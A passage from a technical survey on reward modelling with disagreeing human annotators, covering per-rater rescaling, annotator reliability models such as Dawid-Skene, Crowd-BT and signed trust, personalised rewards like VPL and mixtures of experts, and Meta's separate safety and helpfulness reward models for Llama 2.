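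$$\text{rating}_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$. The offset $\beta_j$ is the rating annotator $j$ tends to give a response that the model scores at zero, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points they add for each unit of reward.

The third step shrinks both estimates. For the slope, the formula is

$$\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

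$\alpha_{\text{pop}}$ is the population slope, and $\tau^2$ measures how much raters' true slopes vary. Raj estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance that sampling noise would produce from the variance of the fitted slopes. $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's slope, which falls as the rater rates more responses or responses of more varied quality.

Suppose a rater's fitted slope is 1.8, the population slope is 1.0 and the weight $\omega_j$ is 0.25. The shrunk slope is 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.2. A weight of 0.25 means that the noise in this rater's fitted slope has three times the variance of the real differences between raters, so most of the gap between 1.8 and 1.0 is probably noise. If the rater gave three times as many similar ratings and the fitted slope stayed at 1.8, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the shrunk slope to 1.4.

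Raj tested the method by predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points out of 100.

| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model without rescaling | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Compared with using one line for everyone, fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error by 7.02% without shrinkage and 8.58% with it. Shrinkage therefore added little on average, but it mattered more for people who had given few ratings. With shrinkage, a personal line outperformed the common one from about five ratings per person, whereas without shrinkage it took about 20 to match the common one. At around three ratings, even the shrunk line was worse, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has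 given five.

Most of the improvement came from the offset. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. The offset still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information. The main benefit on PRISM therefore comes from knowing whether a person generally gives high or low ratings.

Some of that may come from the conversations rather than the rater's habits. A participant whose conversations contained poor answers will look harsh unless the reward model gives those answers low scores, which it may not do because preference pairs don't teach it to compare answers to different prompts. In the main test, Raj held out individual ratings at random, so the line for each rater could be fitted to other ratings from the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the error reduction fell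 from 8.58% to 5.88%, and the part due to the offset alone fell from 7.46% to 4.70%. The lower figures are better estimates of what the method would achieve on a new conversation.

PluriHarms, a dataset of 15,000 harm ratings, gives clearer evidence that raters really differ. It has 100 annotators and 150 prompts, so every annotator apparently rated every prompt, and the differences can't come from some annotators getting a bad batch. The method reduced the error there by 9.66%, but only when Raj adjusted both the offset and the slope. Adjusting just one of them made predictions worse, unlike on PRISM.

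The method failed badly in some of Raj's tests on HelpSteer2. When Raj trained reward models to predict how coherent a response was, rescaling increased the error by 171% for Llama 3 8B and by 110% for Yi 1.5 34B, but reduced it by 42% for Phi-3 Medium. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rating attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. The tests therefore provide little evidence about differences between people, and five raters are too few to reliably estimate how much raters vary. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method improved predictions with all three reward models Raj tried, including one based on Llama.

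The failure on MultiPref is more relevant to preference data. Raj derived a formula that uses a short pilot to forecast the improvement, and it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. For MultiPref it predicted an 18.0% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj blames the five-step comparison scale, which violates the method's assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution. It may also matter that comparing two responses already removes the annotator's usual level, since removing that level accounted for most of the improvement on PRISM.

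Even on PRISM, the method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage is most likely to mislead when someone with an unusual scale gave few ratings, because it treats a real difference as noise. If members of a minority tend to give fewer ratings, shrinkage will erase more of their differences than other people's, so Raj recommends checking the results for such groups. Giving each demographic group its own scale wouldn't be a good substitute. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

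A low slope is also ambiguous. The person may use a narrow range of scores, or they may not share the pooled preferences that the reward model learned. The second case calls for a model of that person's tastes.

### Why pair accuracy stays the same

Rescaling can't change which of two responses a rater's line puts first. The difference between the two predicted ratings is

$$(\alpha_j r_A + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j r_B + \beta_j) = \alpha_j\,(r_A - r_B)$$

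The offset cancels, and a positive slope leaves the sign of the difference unchanged, so if the reward model scores A higher, the rescaled version does too for every rater with a positive slope. Raj measured a pair accuracy of 68.34% both with the common line and with shrinkage. Picking the best of several responses also gives the same winner, so benchmarks like RewardBench can't show any benefit. The order stays the same only within one rater. Rescaling can change the order of two responses that different people rated, as it did for P and Q in the first example.

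The cancellation also limits how much a developer can gain from rescaling in pairwise training. If the same annotator rated both responses in every pair, the offset, which produced most of the improvement on PRISM, already cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Only the slope can still change the loss. Raj reports that the average loss on held-out preference pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, and a minority of annotators accounted for the improvement. Raj describes them as people with unusual offsets, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that doesn't depend on the offset.

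The size of the scores matters in reinforcement learning. Raj trained a chatbot with and without the correction, using a published reward model. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point, but training with the corrected reward did not.

Raj obtained higher pair accuracy by using the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and then training a new language model on them with DPO. On participants not in the training data, accuracy rose by 8.8 points for Llama 3 8B in a single run and by an average of 12.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model over seven runs. It isn't clear that rescaling caused the improvement. Within one rater's pairs, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank the responses in the same order, so relabelling with the uncorrected rewards would give almost exactly the same labels. The improvement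 may come from replacing some of the human labels with the reward model's choices, which could remove mistakes but also minority preferences. Comparing the two kinds of relabelling would show whether rescaling contributed.

### Comparing strengths within a group

A developer can skip estimating each annotator's scale by not comparing numbers across annotators. *ResponseRank* does this for preference strength, which is how much an annotator prefers one response to another. It can use a stated strength, such as "slightly better", or an indirect signal, such as how quickly the annotator decided, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. But some annotators are faster overall, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as all the comparisons from one annotator.

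For each comparison in a group, the reward model predicts the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Training then encourages the gaps to follow the ranking of strengths, using the Plackett-Luce model. The method also adds a dummy item with a gap fixed at zero to the end of every ranking, which encourages every chosen response to score above the rejected one. For two comparisons with reward gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, where the first preference is stronger, the probability of the ranking is

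$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

If the model predicts a gap of 1.7 for the stronger preference and 0.5 for the weaker one, this probability is 0.42 and the loss is 0.87. If it swaps the gaps, the probability falls to 0.17 and the loss rises to 1.76. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases because the chosen responses still win by the same gaps. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix in labels that don't record preference strength.

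Only the order within a group matters, so the narrow rater's 15-point difference can count as strong and the wide rater's 30-point difference as weak. The developer never has to convert one rater's points into the other's. However, the method assumes that, for everyone in the group, a higher value means a stronger preference.

The evidence for grouping by annotator comes mainly from simulations in which some artificial annotators were consistently slower than others. In these simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model using only 61 to 83% as much data, and it lost most of its advantage without grouping. On real preferences from MultiPref, ranking comparisons by stated strength within each annotator raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications and answer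 other questions.

The largest improvement on MultiPref, 3.0 points, came from using agreement among the four annotators to measure preference strength, without any grouping. This shows that information about strength can improve a reward model, but it doesn't show that comparing strengths within each annotator's labels does. Measuring agreement also requires several labels for each pair, which HH-RLHF and PRISM don't have.

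### Fixing the unit with absolute judgments

Comparisons leave the unit of reward open, even when all the annotators share a scale. A developer can fix it by adding some absolute judgments, such as whether a response is good, acceptable or bad. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, do this for reward models that predict both an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, which represents how much people disagree about a response. In such a model, the probability of preferring A to B is

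$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons fix neither the unit of the rewards nor their zero point.

Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If a share $q_1$ of judgments put a response above the lower threshold and a share $q_2$ put it above the upper one, the model has two equations for its two unknowns:

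$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 69% of judgments put above "bad" and 31% put above "good" has an average reward of 0.5 and a spread of about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2, so people disagree more about the response. One threshold wouldn't be enough, since a response far above it with a large spread could get the same share of judgments above the threshold as one slightly above it with a small spread.

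The table gives pair accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, for reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B. The last row uses absolute judgments from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
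| Average and spread, with thresholds | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The thresholds help a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P, where the model trained on MultiPref is still worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Fang and colleagues took all of their absolute judgments from AI judges or an existing reward model, so the models with thresholds received extra information about which responses are good. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from copying a stronger model's preferences. A fairer comparison would give the Bradley-Terry model the same information in another form, such as additional preference pairs.

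Fang and colleagues trained on each dataset separately and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores within it. This would cause problems in a mixture of datasets. If a developer set thresholds this way for a dataset of weak responses and one of strong responses, the same share of each would count as "good". Standardising the scores of a bad batch causes the same error. The thresholds have to mark the same level of quality in every dataset. If people supply the judgments, a harsh annotator will also demand more before calling a response good, so the developer still needs some responses that annotators from every dataset have judged.

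## Modelling the individual annotator

Rescaling an annotator's scores can't change which of two responses that person prefers, so it doesn't help when annotators choose opposite responses. To handle these disagreements, a developer has to model the annotators as well as the responses. The simplest models assume that everyone has the same preferences but some people make more mistakes. More flexible models also let preferences vary from person to person, but they need more labels from each annotator.

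### Estimating who is reliable

The statisticians Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 that you can estimate both the right answer for every pair and how often each annotator is right, without knowing either in advance. Their method alternates between weighing the annotators' votes by their estimated accuracy to find the most likely answers, and using those answers to update the accuracy estimates.

Suppose three annotators label the same ten pairs. They all agree on three pairs. The first is the odd one out on one, and the second and third are each the odd one out on three. If you begin by treating the majority's choice as the right answer, the first annotator is 90% accurate and the others are 70% accurate.

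Next, you use those accuracies to reconsider the answers. On the pair where the first annotator stood alone, the odds that this annotator was right and the other two were wrong are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.65$$

which is a probability of 62%. One accurate annotator now outweighs two mediocre ones, so the most likely answer changes. You then recalculate the accuracies, weighting each possible answer by its probability. The first annotator stays at 90%, the others fall to 63%, and the probability on the disputed pair rises to 75%.

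You would normally repeat this until the estimates stop changing. With only ten pairs, though, the first annotator's estimated accuracy rises towards 100%, and the method ends up copying that person's labels. It needs many more labels per person to be useful.

The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can also represent someone who tends to pick whichever response is on the left. But it needs several annotators per pair, so it can't be used on HH-RLHF or PRISM. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If two crowdworkers are both biased towards long answers, they will often agree, and the method will count that agreement as accuracy.

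Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013, applies the same idea to comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write it as

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred to } B) = q_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $q_j$ is the probability that annotator $j$ reports their preference correctly instead of backwards. If $q_j$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If it is 0.5, the annotator's labels carry no information.

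The formula limits the damage from misclicks. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 4, and an annotator picks B. In ordinary training, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With $q_j$ at 0.9, it is only 0.12, because a misclick is a much more likely explanation than a real preference for B.

Crowd-BT works even when annotators label different pairs, as long as their comparisons connect the responses to one another. The original version ranks a fixed list of items, but a reward model can supply the scores instead.

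### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an annotator

Hosseini and colleagues give each annotator a single number, called trust, that multiplies the reward gap:

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(t_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Different trust values can represent the careful and hurried annotators from earlier. If both groups see the same reward gap of 2.20, a trust of 1 gives the careful group's 90% accuracy and a trust of 0.18 gives the hurried group's 60%. An annotator with zero trust chooses at random. An annotator with negative trust tends to pick the worse response, so the reward model learns from the opposite of each of their labels.

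The reward model and the trust values train together. For each label, the update to an annotator's trust is proportional to

$$(y - \sigma(t_j\Delta))\,\Delta$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose an annotator's trust is zero and the reward gap is 2. Choosing A contributes +1 to the update and choosing B contributes −1. Trust therefore rises for people who usually agree with the current reward model and falls for people who usually disagree with it.

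Estimating how much to trust each annotator is circular, because the reward model comes from the same labels. If you reverse the sign of every reward and every trust value, the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the labels fit the reversed reward model equally well. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in everyone and all rewards at zero. The first training steps then work like ordinary pooling, and the majority determines the sign of the rewards.

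The test used simulated annotators whose preferences were reliable, random or reversed. The table shows how often 200 runs ended with rewards that were not inverted.

| Four annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten annotators. Starting from zero, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It was near chance when the two were equal in number and failed when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones.

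Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots from preferences, with one annotator in four reversed. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Trusting everyone equally produced almost no successes, and the best method for filtering out suspicious labels produced about half as many as signed trust. The advantage of signed trust was smaller when the fourth annotator was random instead of reversed. On a walking task, the Crowd-BT formula with the same reward network learned more slowly than signed trust and reached a lower final performance.

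In all these experiments, the reversed annotators really were wrong, but with real people the method can't distinguish someone who labels backwards from someone with different preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer lists and 20% prefer paragraphs, and everyone chooses their favourite format 80% of the time. Under ordinary pooling, lists win 68% of the comparisons and the reward gap is 0.75. With signed trust, the people who prefer paragraphs get a trust of −1, so their choices of paragraphs are counted as choices of lists. The gap grows to 1.39, the same as if everyone preferred lists.

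Signed trust can reverse a minority's labels so that they count against what its members prefer, whereas pooling only outvotes them. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would give the same answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing labels is appropriate only when annotators share an objective. A developer could check this with some pairs that have an objectively right answer. Someone who misread the instructions will probably get those backwards too, but someone with unusual tastes won't.

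People also rarely disagree with the majority about everything. In another simulation, an annotator who reversed only some labels at random received a trust near or slightly above zero. Someone who shares the majority's view of accuracy but not of style could get a similar score, and the reward model would then lose their useful labels on accuracy.

Estimating trust requires annotator codes. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, propose an alternative for datasets without them. Their method extends DPO by assuming that the strength $b$ of each preference comes from a distribution, whose shape it learns during training:

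$$L = -\log\big(\text{average over } b \text{ of } \sigma(b\,\Delta)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator chooses the response that the model scores 4 points lower. With the strength fixed at 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 2%. If the strength is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the probability rises to 16%, so the label changes the model less. The strength is always positive, so the method never reverses anyone's labels, but it also can't identify whose labels are weak.

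On PRISM, Imai and colleagues increased the average margin across demographic groups compared with DPO, without reducing it much across all pairs. The margin is the log probability the model assigns to the preferred response minus the log probability it assigns to the rejected one. A larger average margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model assigns the preferred response the higher probability more often.

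### Preferences for particular features

A person who likes paragraphs isn't unreliable, so it makes more sense to record that preference directly. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment by giving each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient for a feature in their regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma\ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

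As before, $z$ shows which response has more of the feature, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The average effect is $\beta$, and $\tau$ measures how much the effect varies between annotators. The table lists the five features whose effects varied most. The last column gives the estimated share of annotators whose preference goes against the average.

| The response... | Average effect | Spread between people | Opposite preference |
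|---|---|---|---|
| uses paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| drafts text as prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| gives practical suggestions without an ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Movva and colleagues report the 18%. The other percentages are estimates rather than counts of people. Each is the share of a normal curve, with the given average and spread, that falls on the opposite side of zero from the average. These estimates would be wrong if the real distribution had two separate peaks.

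The researchers then tested whether a personal coefficient improves predictions. They fitted a general model to the half of annotators who had given the fewest labels. For each remaining annotator, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to estimate a personal coefficient for paragraphs and lists, and kept the other coefficients fixed. They shrank each estimate towards the population average, as Raj did for rating scales.

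With 16 conversations, this improved predictions on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The gain is small partly because it comes from a single preference. Most people are fairly close to the average on it, and many pairs don't differ in format. When only a few conversations were available, choosing the ones where the format differed most helped.

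The method is deliberately restricted to one feature so that a developer can let a reward model learn that someone likes paragraphs without letting it learn their politics. Learning their politics might lead a chatbot to tell people what they already believe.

### Learning a profile from a few choices

Another approach is to let the model discover which differences between people matter. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, has two parts. An encoder reads several of a person's labelled pairs and produces a profile $z$, which is a short list of numbers. The reward model then scores each response using the profile as well as the text. The two parts train together to maximise

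$$\text{average over people of}\;\Big[\log P(\text{labels} \mid z) \;-\; \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{pairs})\,\|\,N(0, I)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is higher when the profile helps predict the person's choices. The encoder produces a probability distribution $q$ over profiles, and the second term penalises $q$ more the further it is from a standard distribution used for everyone. A few odd choices therefore shouldn't produce an extreme profile.

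Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. The test used only pairs on which they disagreed. An ordinary Llama 2 reward model with 7 billion parameters got 47% right, about the same as guessing, and VPL got 76%. With four simulated users and the older GPT-2, the scores were 53% and 61%. VPL built each user's profile from their answers to two to eight questions from a fixed set, and it still beat the ordinary model when a quarter of those answers were wrong.

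Real people are harder to predict. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested several methods on 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 preference pairs each, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. They kept mainly pairs that divided a panel of five AI judges. VPL predicted 58% of preferences correctly on PRISM and 55 to 57% on Arena, where the margin of error was nearly 6 points. Some of that accuracy must come from learning what these users like on average, so the profiles themselves add less than the full margin above 50%.

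Ryan and colleagues' own method writes the profile in words. A language model generates possible reasons for each of the person's choices, and the method keeps those that best help the model predict the person's other choices. The method then combines these reasons into a short description and gives it to an AI judge, along with some of the person's past choices. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the method raised accuracy from 54% to 62% on Arena and from 53% to 55% on PRISM. One advantage of a written profile is that the user can read it and object to it.

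VPL can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model sometimes ignores the profile and behaves as if everyone had the same preferences. They think this happens because a few noisy choices are hard to summarise, while the reward model can already predict many labels from the text of the responses. On a simple dataset about pets, VPL worked with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but failed in this way with an 8-billion-parameter one, so a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

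Kim and Kim test for this failure by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each of one person's pairs, then giving the swapped pairs to the encoder as if they came from a new person. The new person disagrees with the real one on every pair, so their profiles should be very different. If the profiles are almost the same, the encoder has learned nothing about the person. When VPL was working, the average profile reversed its sign after the swap and the uncertainty around it stayed the same. Kim and Kim add a term to the training loss that encourages this pattern, which reduced the problem and improved predictions.

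### Mixtures of experts

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use several reward networks, called experts, instead of a profile for each person. A router decides how much weight each expert gets:

$$r(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(x)\,r_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is a short recording of a simulated robot's behaviour, $r_k(x)$ is the score from expert $k$, and the weights $g_k(x)$ add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues trained this system on preferences from 100 crowdworkers and then used its scores to train robots to run and hop.

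With 100 annotators, robots trained with the mixture scored an average of 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same network with a single expert. The researchers then repeated the experiment with fewer annotators but the same number of preference pairs. With 10 annotators, the two systems scored almost the same. As the pool grew, the single-expert network got worse and the mixture stayed about the same. On a separate set of robot arm tasks, which had only 10 annotators, the mixture's average advantage was also small, at 74.6% success against 73.4%.

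Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts capture different people's criteria, but that can't be the whole explanation. The router's only input is the robot's behaviour, with no information about who labelled it. The mixture can therefore apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but it has to make the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about the same pair.

The mixture was also less affected by random errors. Reversing an extra 10% of the labels lowered its score by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the single network. Random errors don't reflect anyone's criteria, so part of the benefit probably comes from averaging several networks. A useful comparison would be a mixture whose router also receives the annotator's code.

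### Memorised annotators

The more parameters a model has for each person, the more easily it can memorise their labels instead of learning their preferences. A model that gives each person separate weights for 32 features could often reproduce all 19 choices of a typical PRISM participant, even if that person had chosen at random.

Reward models can memorise facts about annotators even without codes. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, leaving out a different group of users each time. For every pair, they compared the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the preferred response with the average from models that weren't trained on it. The memorisation score is the difference, so averages of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.3.

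In Community Alignment, information about the user was the second-best predictor of memorisation, mainly because the reward models did badly on new users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second recruitment wave, added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that they did not differ from other users in their English or the topics they discussed, and suggest that the models had memorised traces of the recruitment wave. The same pattern could appear if this group had unusual preferences or labelled less consistently, since a model would then have to memorise their choices to get them right.

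In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned the style of the popular models and had to memorise the cases where someone preferred a less popular one. A personal profile could similarly record which chatbot someone likes, and that information would be useless once the chatbot is gone.

The way a developer splits the data can hide all of this. If some of a person's pairs are in the training set and others are in the test set, a high score might show only that the model recognises the person. To measure how well the model will serve new users, the developer has to hold out all the pairs from some people. For existing users, holding out whole conversations is enough, though this can still change the results a lot. Raj's rescaling method lost about a third of its benefit when tested this way.

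### Demographic groups as a substitute

Most annotators give few labels, so one option is to model groups instead of individuals. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists over paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, and that reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics. But these findings come from tests of whether a difference exists, and in a dataset this large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

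In a more practical test, Ryan and colleagues used Llama models to predict PRISM participants' choices with no information about the person, with their demographic details, or with examples of their earlier choices. The margin of error for each figure is about 1.2 points.

| Information about the person | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
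| Demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Earlier choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

The smallest model benefited from demographic details but not from an annotator's earlier choices, presumably because it takes a capable model to work out what someone's choices have in common. The largest model benefited from earlier choices but not from demographic details, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that preferences vary widely within countries and little between them. A developer with a capable model and even a few of a person's choices should rely on those choices rather than on demographic details.

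Groups are more useful for checking whether a model serves some people worse than others. When Imai and colleagues trained a language model with ordinary DPO, the education groups with the fewest labels tended to have the lowest margins on both PRISM and Community Alignment. The average over all pairs did not show this because those groups contributed so little to it.

### From individual rewards to one chatbot

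The models in this section differ in what they need and in what they can do for someone whose labels weren't in the training data.

| Model | Labels it needs | Prediction for a new person | How one chatbot can serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Annotator codes and several annotators per pair | None, unless a reward model trains on the estimated answers | Use the most likely answer for each pair |
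| Crowd-BT, signed trust | Annotator codes and comparisons that connect the annotators | The shared reward | Use the shared reward |
| Feature effects | Annotator codes and, for one feature, up to 16 conversations per person | The average effects, until the person has labelled some pairs | Use the average effects |
| VPL | Annotator codes and several pairs per person | A reward based on a few answers | The developer has to choose a rule |
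| PrefMoE | No codes, but many annotators | The same reward as for everyone else | Use the mixture's reward |

VPL doesn't need to compromise between users if the chatbot can adapt to each one. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the profile as input and behaves differently for different people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) mentions the alternative of generating several responses and using the personal reward to pick the best.

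If everyone has to get the same chatbot, the personal rewards can be averaged, but their scales may differ. Suppose one of three users has a reward gap of 6 in favour of A, and the other two have gaps of 2 in favour of B. The average gap is 0.67 in favour of A, even though most users prefer B. Comparisons can't show whether the first user cares more or just answers more consistently.

Poddar and colleagues had a similar problem when training one policy on many users' rewards. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to other responses in the data, which puts every user's scores on the same scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the three users would choose A with probabilities of 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.41, so B wins.

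However, averaging these probabilities over all users gives the Borda count, which ordinary pooling already produces. A developer who estimates each user's personal reward and then combines them this way does much more work to get roughly the same ranking.

Personal rewards are more useful if the developer wants a different rule. For example, the developer can give every person equal weight, even if some labelled ten times as many pairs as others, or choose the response that is best for whoever likes it least. In the example, that is A, because the two users who prefer B still have a 12% chance of choosing A, whereas the first user has only a 0.2% chance of choosing B.

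## Separate outputs or instructions for each labelling standard

Annotator profiles are useful when nobody has recorded why the labels differ. But the developer often knows which standard each label follows, because each dataset came with its own instructions. The reward model can then learn the standards separately, without annotator codes. The four main designs differ in how much of the model the standards share.

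| Design | What the standards share | What stays separate | What the developer chooses later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | The starting model, and any data used for both | All the trained weights | Which model's score counts |
| One output per attribute | The network | The last layer | How much weight each output gets |
| The standard as text | The whole model | The text in the input | Which text to attach |
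| Separate models, merged afterwards | The merged model | The training runs | The proportions of the merger |

With ordinary pooling, the question in the last column is settled during training, mostly by how many labels come from each source. These designs leave that choice for someone to make after training.

### Separate reward models

For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators labelled the two kinds of data under different guidelines, and the researchers expected a single model to have difficulty scoring both well.

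The two models still shared a lot of data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness labels, plus equal parts of its safety labels and open datasets. The safety model trained on 90% safety data, from Meta's labels and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and 10% helpfulness data. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and 1.5 million from open datasets, most of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Touvron and colleagues started with the open data while they waited for their own labels. They kept it because it didn't seem to make the reward models worse and because they hoped the variety would make the models harder to exploit. They don't report accuracy with and without the open data, so it's hard to know how small an effect they could have noticed. Since Meta had so many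 labels of its own, even a slight bias in the open data should do some harm, unless the models could tell the sources apart.

The table shows pair accuracy on held-out data. The clearest pairs are those in which annotators called one response "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, clearest | 94.3% | 89.9% |
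| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, clearest | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own standard, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, models trained on one standard did worse than chance on the other. Meta's models had seen some of each other's data, and in 47% of the safety pairs both responses were safe, so the choice may often have depended on helpfulness. The gap was larger on the clearest safety pairs, where the helpfulness model made nearly twice as many mistakes as the safety model. The table doesn't include a single model trained on all the data, so it can't show whether two models were better than one.

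To train the chatbot, Meta had to turn the two scores, each between 0 and 1, into one reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The rule can also rank responses wrongly, because it compares scores from models that have no common scale. On a prompt with no safety tag, for example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.12 gets a reward of 0.12. That ranks it above a safe but useless response whose helpfulness score, and therefore reward, is 0.05.

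A developer may want to know whether two standards conflict enough to justify separating them. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called alignment dimension conflict. They train a reward model on all the data, make a copy for each attribute, and train each copy further on that attribute alone. They then square any losses in accuracy on the other attributes and average the squares. If extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 4 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points, the conflict is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. But accuracy can also fall when the standards are compatible, because a model can forget what it learned earlier when it is trained on something else. Training another copy on an unrelated dataset would show how much of the loss is due to forgetting.

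### One output for each attribute

A cheaper design uses one network with several outputs. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, and each attribute $k$ has its own weights $v_k$ for converting that list into a score. A label for correctness changes the correctness weights and the shared network, but not the weights for the other attributes. A small dataset can therefore benefit from what the network learned elsewhere. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to combine such scores:

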